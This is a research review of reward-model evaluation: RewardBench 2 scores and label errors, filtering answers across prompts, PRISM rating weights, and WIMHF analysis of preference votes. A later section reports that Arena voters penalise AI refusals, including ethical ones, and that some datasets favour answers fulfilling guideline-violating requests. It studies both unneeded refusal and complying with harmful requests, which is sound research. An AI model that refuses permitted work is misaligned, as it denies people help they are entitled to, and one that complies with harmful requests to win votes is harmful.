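Averaging the scores of several categories can hide a failure in the same way. *VERA* (2026) describes a method for adapting language models that judge answers, using existing judgements and votes from Arena. The adapted judges beat those trained by two other methods on five of the six categories of the widely used benchmark RewardBench 2. On the sixth, safety, adaptation reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 50.4% for the 8-billion-parameter judge and from 81.1% to 57.3% for the 14-billion-parameter one.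 The benchmark's overall score is a plain average of the six categories, so a gain of just over six points in each of the other five would cancel the smaller judge's 31-point fall.

An apparent failure in one category can also result from the choice of categories. If a developer groups prompts by how much raters disagreed, even a perfect model will have lower accuracy in the contested group, because no model can agree with all the raters when they disagree with each other. Similarly, a reward model may do worse on code than on stories only because the two answers in each code pair were closer in quality and so harder to rank.

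### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,865 test items. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased requests that people typed into chatbots. In every category but one, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones. The reward model has to score the right answer highest, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

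| Category | Prompts | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | GPT-4o sorts answers into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet must agree on the most accurate |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checks a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Math | 183 | A majority vote among models' answers, plus checks by hand |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies written rules about when to refuse, plus checks by hand |
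| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers wrote questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow" |

The Ties score depends on whether the model scores every right answer above every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A model that scores red far above green when both are right would lose points.

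None of the six categories in RewardBench 2 measures agreement with raters, so a low score reflects errors by some other standard. Factuality, Math, Precise instruction following and Ties measure correctness, and Focus measures whether an answer addresses the prompt. Safety comes closest to measuring preference, but its labels follow a written policy, and Malik and colleagues left out several kinds of request where people disagree about what a model should do. They avoided preference labels because they regard them as subjective.

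The two standards can give very different results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which includes a test based on human votes from Arena. Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their own reward models on PPE and RewardBench 2 and found a correlation of 0.89 between the scores. Much of that correlation comes from the two weakest models, which were among those they had deliberately trained badly. Without those two, the correlation between the published scores is only about 0.35. One reward model scored 41.4 on RewardBench 2 and another scored 72.6, but they matched 62.2% and 63.2% of the human preferences in PPE. A low ceiling on agreement with raters may partly explain this, because it leaves little room between the scores of a mediocre model and a perfect one.

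The published category scores of three reward models show where the models perform worst. Two are 8-billion-parameter models from the developer Skywork, and the third is a 70-billion-parameter model that Malik and colleagues trained.

| Reward model | Factuality | Precise instruction following | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
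| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 79.9 | 50.0 | 77.0 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 72.9 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 88.3 | 76.1 |

These models date from 2025, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski still used the second in their 2026 experiments. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page, part of a database of test results, lists RewardBench 2 as not yet saturated.

Precise instruction following is the weakest category for all three. Small models do even worse. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports scores of 28.1 and 23.1 for conventionally trained reward models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, close to the 25 expected from guessing. But the category has only 160 prompts, so a score of 50 has a margin of error of almost eight points.

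The labels in Precise instruction following are less reliable than those in the other categories. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested 114 models on seven benchmarks and estimated each model's general ability. If an item is sound, more capable models should be more likely to pick the labelled answer. Where they were less likely to, Land and Bikel flagged the label as probably wrong. They flagged 21% of the items in Precise instruction following, and between 7% and 10% in Factuality, Math, Safety and Focus.

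Across the seven benchmarks, 81% of the flagged items were found to be mislabelled or to have no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. GPT-5.4 made most of these checks by weighing the judgments of several strong models, so a mistake that strong models share could count as a faulty label. If the flags are broadly right, though, a model that always picked the better answer might score only around 80 in Precise instruction following.

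The audit also gives reason to doubt the top row of the table. On preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with 78% of the flagged labels, while comparable reward models agreed with 38%. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may overlap with the benchmarks, or that its developers tuned it too closely to them, but couldn't check because Skywork has not released the data. Either way, part of its 16-point lead over its sister model in Precise instruction following may come from fitting flawed labels.

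Faulty labels can even make a reward model appear to have the bias that a benchmark is meant to detect. RM-Bench tests whether style misleads reward models. In the hard part of its chat category, the answer labelled better is concise, and the answer labelled worse is detailed but contains a planted error. Land and Bikel flagged 32% of these items. They explain that forcing an answer to be concise can harm it more than the planted error harms the detailed one. A reward model that prefers the detailed answer in such a pair would seem biased towards length when its choice was reasonable.

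Malik and colleagues also trained reward models on two datasets, separately and together, using five starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One dataset contained 80,000 pairs that Skywork had selected from existing datasets, and the other contained 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. Adding the larger dataset to the smaller one raised the average score for all five models, and Factuality rose by 10 to 16 points. But Focus fell in all five cases, by 1.5 to 4.8 points, and Safety fell in four. These falls are only suggestive, because they are small and each result is the best of several training runs. They fit the concern that a larger pool can raise the average score while lowering scores in particular categories.

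RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model performs in best-of-n selection better than they predict how well it performs in reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, the average score had a correlation of 0.87 with results on other tasks when the reward model chose among 16 answers. In reinforcement learning, nine reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.7 produced policies that all scored between 59.5 and 60.7 on a set of nine tasks. Another reward model scored 72.9 on the benchmark but was built on a different language model from the policy, and the resulting policy scored only 54.5, up from 54.1 before training.

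### Prompts with more than one acceptable answer

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) sorted prompts by whether they allow one correct answer or several, rather than by topic. They drew 150 pairs of answers from six datasets, and three annotators assigned each pair to a category by majority vote. The annotators also estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The researchers compared the average estimates with the predictions of a small open reward model based on DeBERTa, a language model from before the chatbot era.

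The correlation was 0.802 for the 44 pairs with a single correct answer and 0.572 for the 106 pairs with several. The average error in the predicted share of people was 16 percentage points for the first group and 26 for the second. With samples of this size, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference in correlation.

A more serious complication is that some of the pairs came from datasets the reward model had not seen in training, where it generally did worse. These made up roughly a third of the pairs with several correct answers and a fifth of those with one. Both proportions are based on the study's counts, which are slightly inconsistent.

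Among pairs from familiar datasets alone, the correlations were 0.835 and 0.691, a difference that could be due to chance. The annotators were also guessing what other people would prefer, so the study did not directly measure the rater ceiling.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested a correction that trains the reward model to leave a larger score gap where people would probably agree. They had a language model judge each training pair ten times. To encourage a wider gap, they subtracted a margin from the score gap before computing the loss. The margin was 1 if all ten judgements agreed and zero if they split five to five. The correlation for prompts with several correct answers rose from 0.572 to 0.626, and it hardly changed for the others.

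Later work tested newer models on a narrower version of the problem. The Ties scores of 73 to 88 in the table suggest that strong reward models usually separate right answers from wrong ones without arbitrarily favoring some right ones by a large margin. The small models in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* scored about 6. Ties covers questions where the right answers are equally good, so it doesn't show whether a reward model can predict how many people would prefer one acceptable story to another.

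### Choosing answers across prompts

All the measures so far compare answers to the same prompt. Developers also use reward models to filter training data, for example by scoring a large collection of answers to many prompts and keeping the top 30%. Prompt offsets cancel when the answers share a prompt, but they can change which answers this filter keeps. Adding 2 points to the score of every answer to a medical question can move all of those answers into the selected set and push out answers about code.

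Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed the Poolwise protocol to test this use. It takes a pool of answers with human ratings or another outside measure of quality, keeps a fixed fraction with the highest reward model scores, and reports the average quality of the answers kept. It reports accuracy within prompts separately.

Their main training experiment used HelpSteer, where each prompt has four answers and one rater scored each answer for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For one prompt, let r̄ be the reward model's average score and h̄ the average human rating. The squared error of the scores then splits into two parts:

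average squared error = (error in the differences between answers) + (r̄ − h̄)².

The researchers trained three versions of the same model, which differed only in the last term. One version received the correct average rating for each prompt, another received averages shuffled among prompts, and the third had no such term. They trained on 5,239 prompts with five random seeds per version, and tested on 1,123 others. These are the results for the model with 1.7 billion parameters:

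| Training target for the prompt average | Accuracy within prompts | Average rating of the selected 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.753 | 3.345 |
| Shuffled | 0.747 | 3.234 |
| None | 0.761 | 3.226 |

The version without a target had the best accuracy within prompts, but the answers it selected were rated 0.118 points lower than those selected by the correctly trained version (interval 0.072 to 0.160). Random selection would have given a rating of 2.850, so omitting the prompt average lost about a quarter of the benefit of filtering. The same reversal appeared in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, where the version without a target had higher accuracy (0.742 compared with 0.734) but selected answers rated 0.095 points lower.

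The reversal did not occur with training pairs from HelpSteer2, where the version with correct averages had both the best accuracy of the three and the best selection. A 1.7-billion-parameter model given ordinary Bradley–Terry training on those pairs was almost as accurate within prompts (0.668 against 0.681) but selected answers rated 0.180 points lower. This fits the mathematics, since the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine the offsets.

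Subtracting each prompt's average score removes the offsets, but it can also remove real differences in quality between prompts. For example, if two answers to a medical question have ratings of 3.5 and 3.0, two answers to a coding question have ratings of 2.0 and 1.0, and the reward model's scores equal the ratings, a filter that keeps the top two scores selects both medical answers, with an average rating of 3.25. After subtraction, the scores are 0.25 and −0.25 for the medical answers and 0.5 and −0.5 for the coding answers. The filter now selects the better answer to each question, and the average rating falls to 2.75. The score gap within each prompt is unchanged, but the filter has lost the information that both medical answers were good.

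Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found this effect in six released reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they generated twelve more answers and subtracted the average score of these from the score of each of the four rated answers. This lowered the average helpfulness of the selected 30% by 0.07 to 0.33 points. In the worst case, half of the selected answers changed. The new answers had an average rating of 2.65 and the ones they replaced had 3.31, so the loss was 0.50 × (3.31 − 2.65) = 0.33. Selection had shifted from prompts with well-rated answers to prompts with poorly rated ones.

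On IFEval, the share of selected answers that followed instructions also fell, by 6 to 11 percentage points. On a set of news summaries, four of the six models did clearly worse, and the other two changed little.

For data that span categories, these results are a reason not to subtract averages by default, but they don't show that raw scores are comparable between categories. In HelpSteer2, all 17 released models that the researchers checked gave lower average scores to answers to longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, although human ratings showed no clear difference. A filter based on those scores would discard some answers because of their prompts. A fixed cut-off also transfers badly between datasets. For five of the six main models, a cut-off that kept 30% of one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2.

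A developer can check whether a reward offset between categories is skewing the filter by rating a random sample of answers from each category and comparing the average rating with the share that the filter keeps. If coding answers are as good as medical ones but pass the filter half as often, the offset is causing the difference. If the coding answers are worse, keeping an equal share from each category would lower the quality of the data, though a developer might still accept that to keep enough code in the training set.

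It is still unclear whether better selection leads to a better policy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some policies on data filtered with raw scores and others on data filtered with centred scores. Both kinds won 50% to 51% of comparisons against the starting model. The language models judging these comparisons often changed their judgements when the order of the two answers was reversed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

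## How the weights behind ratings change with the request in the PRISM data

The calculations with explanations and factual questions assumed that raters want different things from different requests. A public dataset called PRISM can be used to check how far real raters do. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, in late 2023. They asked each participant to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about the participant's values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening prompt. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. No guidelines defined a good answer, so the ratings reflect the participants' own standards.

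In the working paper *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (October 2026), Chen, Zheng and Zhu reanalysed the ratings of the opening answers. Their sample has 29,347 answers from 7,978 conversations with 1,396 participants. They estimated how much each of twelve features contributed to a rating, and whether the contributions depended on the request. The estimates describe how raters weigh these features across categories of request, but the ratings don't show whether reward models have the same weights.

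### Comparing answers to the same prompt

A plain correlation between length and rating could mislead. Suppose a generous rater asks for explanations, and gives 80 points to an answer of 70 words and 76 to one of 90 words. A strict rater asks quick questions, and gives 40 points to an answer of 20 words and 36 to one of 40 words. Across the four answers, longer ones tend to have much higher ratings, even though each rater preferred the shorter of the two answers they rated. Subtracting each conversation's average rating leaves +2 for the shorter answer and −2 for the longer one in both conversations.

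Chen and colleagues make the same correction with a regression:

s = α_c + Σ β_k x_k + μ_m + π_p + ε

In this model, s is the rating of one answer in conversation c, and α_c is the general level of ratings in that conversation. α_c absorbs the rater's generosity and the prompt's difficulty, and cancels like a prompt offset. The terms μ_m and π_p adjust for the language model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen, and ε is the residual. Each x_k is the amount of feature k, measured in standard deviations of the differences within conversations, so the weight β_k is the number of rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in feature k, with the other features held fixed.

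Length had the largest weight, at 5.56 points. Relevance, measured as the similarity between the prompt and answer embeddings, had a weight of 3.69. Refusals and disclaimers such as "as an AI" had a weight of −2.14, and lists and headings had a weight of 1.93. Cautionary phrases, such as advice to consult a professional, made almost no difference (0.05). These weights are modest compared with the 52-point range of ratings in a typical conversation. The model and position terms alone explained 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this to 26%.

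The regression can't control for unmeasured differences between answers to the same prompt. Nobody checked the answers for correctness, so if longer answers were also correct more often, the weight on length includes some of the effect of correctness. The model term helps because it accounts for the advantage of a language model that is both wordy and accurate on average. Later turns provide a stricter check, since participants rated two answers from the same model. In those turns, the weights kept their signs but were closer to zero, at 1.84 for length, 1.12 for relevance and −0.81 for refusals.

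The weight on length also applies only to a narrow range of lengths. Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to stay within 50 words, and the median answer in the reanalysis has 57. The ratings show that people in 2023 tended to prefer, say, 70 words to 40, but they are poor evidence on whether anyone wants 700 words from a current model.

### What changes with the request

To see whether the weights depend on the request, Chen and colleagues let five of them vary with conversation type and prompt length. The baseline is an unguided conversation with a prompt of average length. The table gives the changes from this baseline, with standard errors in parentheses, next to the average weights from the first regression.

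| Feature | Average weight | Change in controversial conversations | Change in conversations about values | Change per standard deviation of prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 | +1.68 (0.41) | +0.96 (0.40) | +1.38 (0.18) |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.69 | −1.43 (0.39) | −0.60 (0.41) | −0.25 (0.18) |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 | +1.18 (0.42) | +0.73 (0.48) | −0.06 (0.19) |
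| Lists and headings | 1.93 | −0.54 (0.51) | −0.50 (0.32) | +0.25 (0.18) |
| Caution phrases | 0.05 | +0.41 (0.42) | +0.01 (0.43) | +0.49 (0.16) |

Four of the fifteen changes remain significant after a Bonferroni correction: the two largest changes in the weight on length, the fall in the weight on relevance in controversial conversations, and the rise in the weight on caution phrases with longer prompts. The reduction in the penalty for refusals narrowly misses significance. Chen and colleagues added this analysis after writing their analysis plan and label it exploratory, so the results need to be confirmed on other data.

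None of the large weights changes sign. The averages cover all three types of conversation, but if each type counts in proportion to its number of conversations, the weights for a prompt of average length are about 4.75 for length, 4.31 for relevance and −2.72 for refusals in unguided conversations, and about 6.43, 2.88 and −1.54 in controversial ones. Length would stop raising ratings in an unguided conversation only if the prompt were 3.4 standard deviations shorter than average. Only the weight for caution phrases starts close enough to zero that it might reverse. By the same arithmetic, it is about +0.4 for a prompt one standard deviation longer than average and −0.6 for one that much shorter, but half a point on a 100-point scale is too small to matter much.

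The order of two answers can reverse even when no weight changes sign. Suppose one answer is a standard deviation longer and the other is 1.3 standard deviations more relevant. In an unguided conversation, the more relevant answer scores higher by 1.3 × 4.31 − 4.75 = 0.9 points. In a controversial one, the longer answer scores higher by 6.43 − 1.3 × 2.88 = 2.7 points. A model with the average weights would score the longer answer 0.8 points higher in both, and so rank the answers wrongly in the unguided conversation. At least for weight changes of the size in the table, such errors occur only when the two answers have similar scores.

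The reason the weights change is less clear. The refusal feature counts both outright refusals and disclaimers, and Kirk and colleagues had found in their own regression that disclaimers lower ratings less than refusals do. If models answered controversial prompts with more disclaimers and fewer refusals, the measured penalty would shrink even if raters' tastes stayed the same. The relevance feature could have a similar problem, because an evasive answer about abortion may repeat as many of the prompt's words as a good one. Participants also chose their own prompts. People who write long prompts may also like long answers, in which case the change with prompt length is partly a difference between raters.

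The three types of conversation are also very broad, and a second analysis by Chen and colleagues suggests that preferences can be opposite within the same type. The analysis divides ratings by each person's typical spread, then estimates how much each weight varies between people and between conversations of the same person. On this scale the weight on length averages 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people and another 0.17 between conversations, which combine to √(0.17² + 0.17²) = 0.24. If the weights follow a bell curve, as the method assumes, length lowers an answer's rating in about one conversation in six.

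For relevance, almost all the variation was between conversations (0.156) rather than between people (0.002). So the usual weights may well reverse for some narrow kinds of request, but the analysis doesn't identify them. Some of the variation could also come from conversations in which the longer answers happened to be worse in ways that no feature captured.

### What raters say matters

Before their conversations, participants rated the importance of various attributes from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 90, factuality 89, good writing 87 and safety 81. The survey didn't ask about length, lists or refusals, yet these were among the best predictors of ratings. Chen and colleagues designed seven features to match the surveyed attributes, such as caution phrases for safety and the density of names and numbers for factuality. Adding these seven to the model and position terms raised the explained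 variation from 19.5% to 22.6%. Adding the five features the survey left out raised it to 23.1%.

People's priorities also did not predict their weights on the matching features. Participants who rated an attribute as relatively important gave its feature only 0.09 points more weight on average (standard error 0.08).

One explanation is that people don't know what drives their ratings. Another is that the features are poor measures of what people had in mind. For example, the number of caution phrases in an answer had almost no relation to how safe participants found it, and participants found longer answers more factual. To separate the explanations, Chen and colleagues replaced each feature with the reputation of the language model that wrote the answer, meaning the average of how well other participants thought that model did on the attribute. People who prioritised an attribute gave higher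 ratings to answers from models with a good reputation for it. The average effect was 0.93 points, and it fell to about zero (−0.06) when the researchers paired each priority with the reputation for a different attribute.

So stated priorities contain information about ratings, and part of the gap comes from measurement problems. It is hard to tell how much, because a model with a good reputation for one attribute usually had one for all of them (the average correlation was 0.92), and the reputations are based only on the answers participants liked best.

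The finding about factuality matters most for someone training a reward model. If raters take length as a sign that an answer is informative, length is already a proxy feature in their judgement before any reward model is trained on the data. Asking raters why they chose an answer probably won't reveal this. In PRISM, participants' reasons closely followed their impression of the named attribute, with a standardised association of 0.55, but the association with the measured difference in length was below 0.05. A participant who picked the longer answer would typically say that it was informative.

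Specific complaints were more informative. Chen and colleagues searched participants' written feedback for requests for shorter or longer answers. For each standard deviation more requests for shorter answers in earlier conversations, the weight participants gave length in later ones was 0.68 points lower. An independent coder who checked a sample found that the search had missed most requests, so the true relation is uncertain. Still, a survey meant to predict how raters weigh length should presumably ask about length.

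### Pooling raters and pooling prompts

Chen and colleagues found that information about the rater barely improved predictions on conversations held out from training, even though people differ this much. A pooled linear model picked the higher-rated of two answers in 65.8% of pairs. They then added one kind of personal information at a time, including survey answers, demographics, reasons, written feedback and the person's other ratings. Written feedback helped most, raising accuracy by 0.13 percentage points (interval 0.02 to 0.24). Demographics combined with experience of AI lowered accuracy by 0.55 points. Replacing the linear model with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, raised accuracy by 1.11 points (interval 0.73 to 1.52) without any personal information.

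This is encouraging for pooling across raters, but it doesn't mean raters are alike. Half the participants had six conversations or fewer, which is very little data for estimating a person's weights. When the researchers estimated each person's weights twice, from two random halves of their conversations, the two estimates correlated at only 0.02, but simulated raters with real, stable differences produced correlations almost as low. With hundreds of ratings per person, the gain could be larger.

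The results also don't measure how much pooling across kinds of prompt hurts a model's predictions. The natural comparison would be with a separate model for each type of conversation. The gain from boosting is only indirect evidence, since about a third of it came from training on comparisons instead of ratings. The rest came from greater flexibility, which can capture weights that depend on other features but also simpler patterns, such as a preference for length that levels off.

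*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in trained policies, using 530 PRISM participants who returned about two years later. Each participant talked to four versions of Meta's Llama without knowing which was which: the released model with 8 billion parameters, one trained on the pooled PRISM ratings, one trained on the same ratings with a learned representation of each participant, and one with a description of the participant in its prompt. The researchers trained the second and third versions with direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

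Participants preferred the personalised version's first answer in 31.8% of trials and the pooled version's in 28.5%, compared with 22.0% for the released model and 17.7% for the one with a description. After full conversations, the personalised version scored 1.46 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale. The preference for the trained versions didn't differ detectably between types of conversation, and it held for emotional wellbeing, a subject missing from the training instructions.

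That fits the absence of sign changes in the PRISM weights, but pooled training need not produce a single set of weights. Kirk and colleagues point out that a model trained on pooled data can learn preferences that depend on the prompt, because different people ask different things. Pooled training certainly taught the preference for longer answers that all three types of conversation share. First answers from the trained versions averaged 355 characters, against 306 for the released model, and every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. Adjusting for length removed much of the pooled version's advantage.

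### A common list of reasons

An earlier study, *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025), seems to support a single set of preferences for all topics. The researchers used 18,319 comparisons from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. For each comparison, GPT-4o read the prompt, both answers and the user's choice, and inferred the likely stylistic reasons for the choice. This produced 4,469 distinct phrases, which GPT-4o grouped into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 that applied to at least 1% of comparisons. The most common were clarity (48% of comparisons), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%).

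Vodrahalli and colleagues report that these 21 categories cover more than 89% of the preferences. They presumably counted each phrase as many times as it occurs, because the category sizes they list add up to only 2,752 of the 4,469 phrases, or about 62%.

They then tested the reasons on 50 people, who each saw 20 comparisons and learned which answer had won. Participants ticked every reason that might explain the result from a list of six options. They ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time, and "other reasons" only 8% of the time. They also ticked GPT-4o's reasons much more often than reasons drawn at random from the same topic. The researchers take this as evidence that the categories work within topics as well as across them.

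This doesn't conflict with the PRISM results, because a common list of reasons is compatible with different weights. In symbols, the score of answer a to prompt x could be

r(x,a) = Σ w_k(x) f_k(a),

where the qualities f_k are the same for every prompt and the weights w_k(x) are not. Vodrahalli and colleagues themselves found large differences between topics. Humour and engagement hardly ever explained a choice about computer science, but were much more common in the arts and humanities. Even "concise" changed its meaning somewhat, and for programming questions it often referred to compact code.

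The list of 21 categories couldn't have ruled out a reversal in any case, because it includes both thoroughness and conciseness. If users always preferred the longer answer on one topic and the shorter answer on another, the same categories would describe both topics equally well.

The method also doesn't measure the weights themselves, because how often a reason comes up depends on the answers as well as on the users. Accuracy, for example, will rarely explain a choice between two accurate answers. A language model supplied the reasons after seeing the outcome, and the people who endorsed them had seen it too. In PRISM, even raters' own reasons had little relation to the length of the answers they chose, so a plausible explanation from a third party is weak evidence of why the original voter chose an answer.

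## Votes against refusals in the LMArena data, and what relabelling them did

Chen and colleagues measured twelve features they had chosen themselves, so they could not have found a preference they had not thought to look for. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe a method called WIMHF, which finds features by comparing the answers and only then uses the votes. They applied it to seven preference datasets. In the votes from Arena, then called LMArena, the strongest pattern was a preference against answers that refuse a request. They then reversed up to 1,000 of these votes and trained a reward model on the relabelled data.

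### Finding the features before looking at the votes

WIMHF first turns each answer into an embedding, here a list of 1,536 numbers, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. The result represents how the two answers differ, but no person can read it. To make it readable, WIMHF uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses the list into a few numbers and approximately rebuilds the original from them. Movva and colleagues allow 32 numbers per pair, of which only about four on average may be nonzero. Under that limit, each number tends to track one recognisable kind of difference. If a number tracks refusals, for example, +2 might mean that answer A refuses and B doesn't, −2 the reverse, and 0 that the two don't differ in this way.

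GPT-5 then reads five pairs with very high values for a feature and proposes a short description of it, such as "refuses user's request". The researchers repeat this with other pairs to get five candidates. To check them, the smaller GPT-5 mini reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits each description better. The researchers keep the description whose marks correlate best with the feature's values, if the correlation is statistically significant. About 20 of the 32 features passed this test in a typical dataset. The average correlation was only 0.33, so the descriptions are rough, and Movva and colleagues advise looking at examples before relying on one.

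The last step is a regression on the votes, with one feature at a time:

P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature and ℓ is the difference in word count, so β measures how the feature relates to winning when length is held fixed. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate by comparing pairs where A has more of the feature with pairs where B does. Because they randomly swapped the order of the answers, a change of −31 percentage points means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 34.5% of the time and the other wins about 65.5%.

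Movva and colleagues call the features that differ between paired answers a dataset's measurable preferences, because votes can only reveal a preference about something that varies. Expressed preferences are the features that also predict the votes. Measurable preferences differ between PRISM and a newer dataset, Community Alignment, even though participants in both were asked to start conversations about their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the topic at all. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers expressing diverse values. These differ in content, such as whether they bring up social justice or practical steps, so even a large number of votes on them couldn't show much about refusals.

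The regression finds correlations and doesn't establish what caused a vote. This matters more for understanding the raters than for predicting a reward model's biases, because the model can learn a correlation whether or not it is causal. How well the features predict the votes also depends on the dataset. Movva and colleagues measured this with AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On Arena, the features alone reached 0.700, almost as high as the 0.716 of a reward model with 3 billion parameters. On HH-RLHF, they reached 0.587 against the reward model's 0.789, so they miss most of what is predictable about the choices there.

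Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method in which a language model reads individual comparisons and proposes principles, missed both the votes against refusals and Arena users' preference for headings and lists. Its principles tended to be general, such as answering the question directly.

### Refusals and jokes in different datasets

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so the features don't match exactly from one to the next. These are the ones closest to a preference for or against refusing:

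| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 | 23% |
| Tulu 3 | Fulfils requests that violate content guidelines | +10 | 15% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |

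The first three rows favour answering, and the last two favour refusing. The Arena feature covers refusals of every kind, whereas the HH-RLHF feature concerns violent or illegal requests, so −31 and −14 measure different things.

To compare the datasets more fairly, Movva and colleagues wrote a common list of twelve features. They had GPT-5 mini mark which answer showed more of each feature in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Some features still helped an answer in one dataset and hurt it in another. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Arena and Reddit but lowered it on HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, which was the most disliked of the twelve features in PRISM. Reddit users liked answers that took a critical stance, but Community Alignment annotators did not. Direct, relevant answers did well in all five datasets.

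When developers mix Arena votes with synthetic safety data, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Nano, the safety data may offset the votes against refusals, but it is unclear by how much.

### Prompts, raters or answers

These reversals could reflect prompt category, since people bring different requests to Reddit and to a chatbot, but the datasets also differ in who judged, what instructions the judges had and where the answers came from. The "answers" in the Reddit data are comments that people wrote, and the winner is the comment with at least twice as many upvotes. PRISM gave its raters no guidelines.

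A different mix of prompts could be enough to reverse a sign even if the raters were identical. Suppose that raters everywhere choose a refusal over a full answer 80% of the time when the request is dangerous and 10% of the time when it is harmless. If 10% of the refusals in one dataset respond to dangerous requests, refusals win

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17%

of their comparisons. In a dataset where 80% of them do, refusals win 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 66%. A reward model that can recognise a dangerous request could fit both datasets without any conflict. If the two groups of raters disagree about the same requests, however, the difference is hidden context, and no single score can satisfy both.

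HH-RLHF allows a comparison within one dataset, which is better evidence than a comparison between datasets. Its annotators disfavoured both answers that engaged with violent or illegal requests and answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected, each by 14 points. Letting the prompt's embedding interact with the answer's also helped more on HH-RLHF, where it raised AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, than on average across all the datasets, where AUC rose from 0.717 to 0.726. So the value of deflecting probably depends on the request. Even within this dataset, though, the annotators' instructions could also explain the results, because one part was collected to measure helpfulness and the other to measure harmlessness.

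An advantage of Arena is that all its voters use the same site and buttons. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from an earlier Arena release, using only single-prompt conversations. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to separate refusals on ethical grounds from those on technical grounds, such as having no access to current prices. The classifier was right 88% of the time.

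| Kind of answer | Wins | Loses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Refusal on technical grounds | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% |

An ethical refusal wins about 14% of the time when ties are excluded, far less than the 34.5% implied by WIMHF, probably because the WIMHF feature is broader. The feature is present in 16% of pairs, whereas Movva and colleagues found an explicit refusal in 8.8%, so it must also include milder reluctance.

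Pasch also found that voters penalized refusals less when the prompt was clearly sensitive, for example because it involved illegal content. This is the most direct evidence here that the weight on refusing changes with the prompt, though it shows a smaller penalty, not a general preference for refusing. Arena users write their own prompts, so those who judged refusals of sensitive requests may also have different tastes from other users. Voters were also more lenient toward refusals that were detailed and addressed the request.

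It seems unlikely that refusals lose votes simply because the models that refuse most are worse. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, modelled Arena users' choices and found that proprietary models refused more often than open ones but gave better answers. If anything, this difference in quality should have made refusals look more popular than they are.

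The dislike of refusals also appears outside Arena. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), flat refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. How the model responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in participants' judgements of whether the response was ethically appropriate, while the intent behind the request accounted for 0.04%. These results suggest that people generally dislike blunt refusals, which would make the instructions given to raters more important than the category of the prompt.

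### A penalty on sustainability

One of the largest effects in Community Alignment is unrelated to safety. Answers that emphasise sustainability have a win rate 34 points lower than competing answers. 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so indifference to the environment may not explain the result.

The examples suggest a simpler reason, and Movva and colleagues conclude that the annotators were rejecting material irrelevant to the request. One person asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer began by arguing that sustainability should come first and recommended renting or buying second-hand. Another wanted help building a first website, and the losing answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting.

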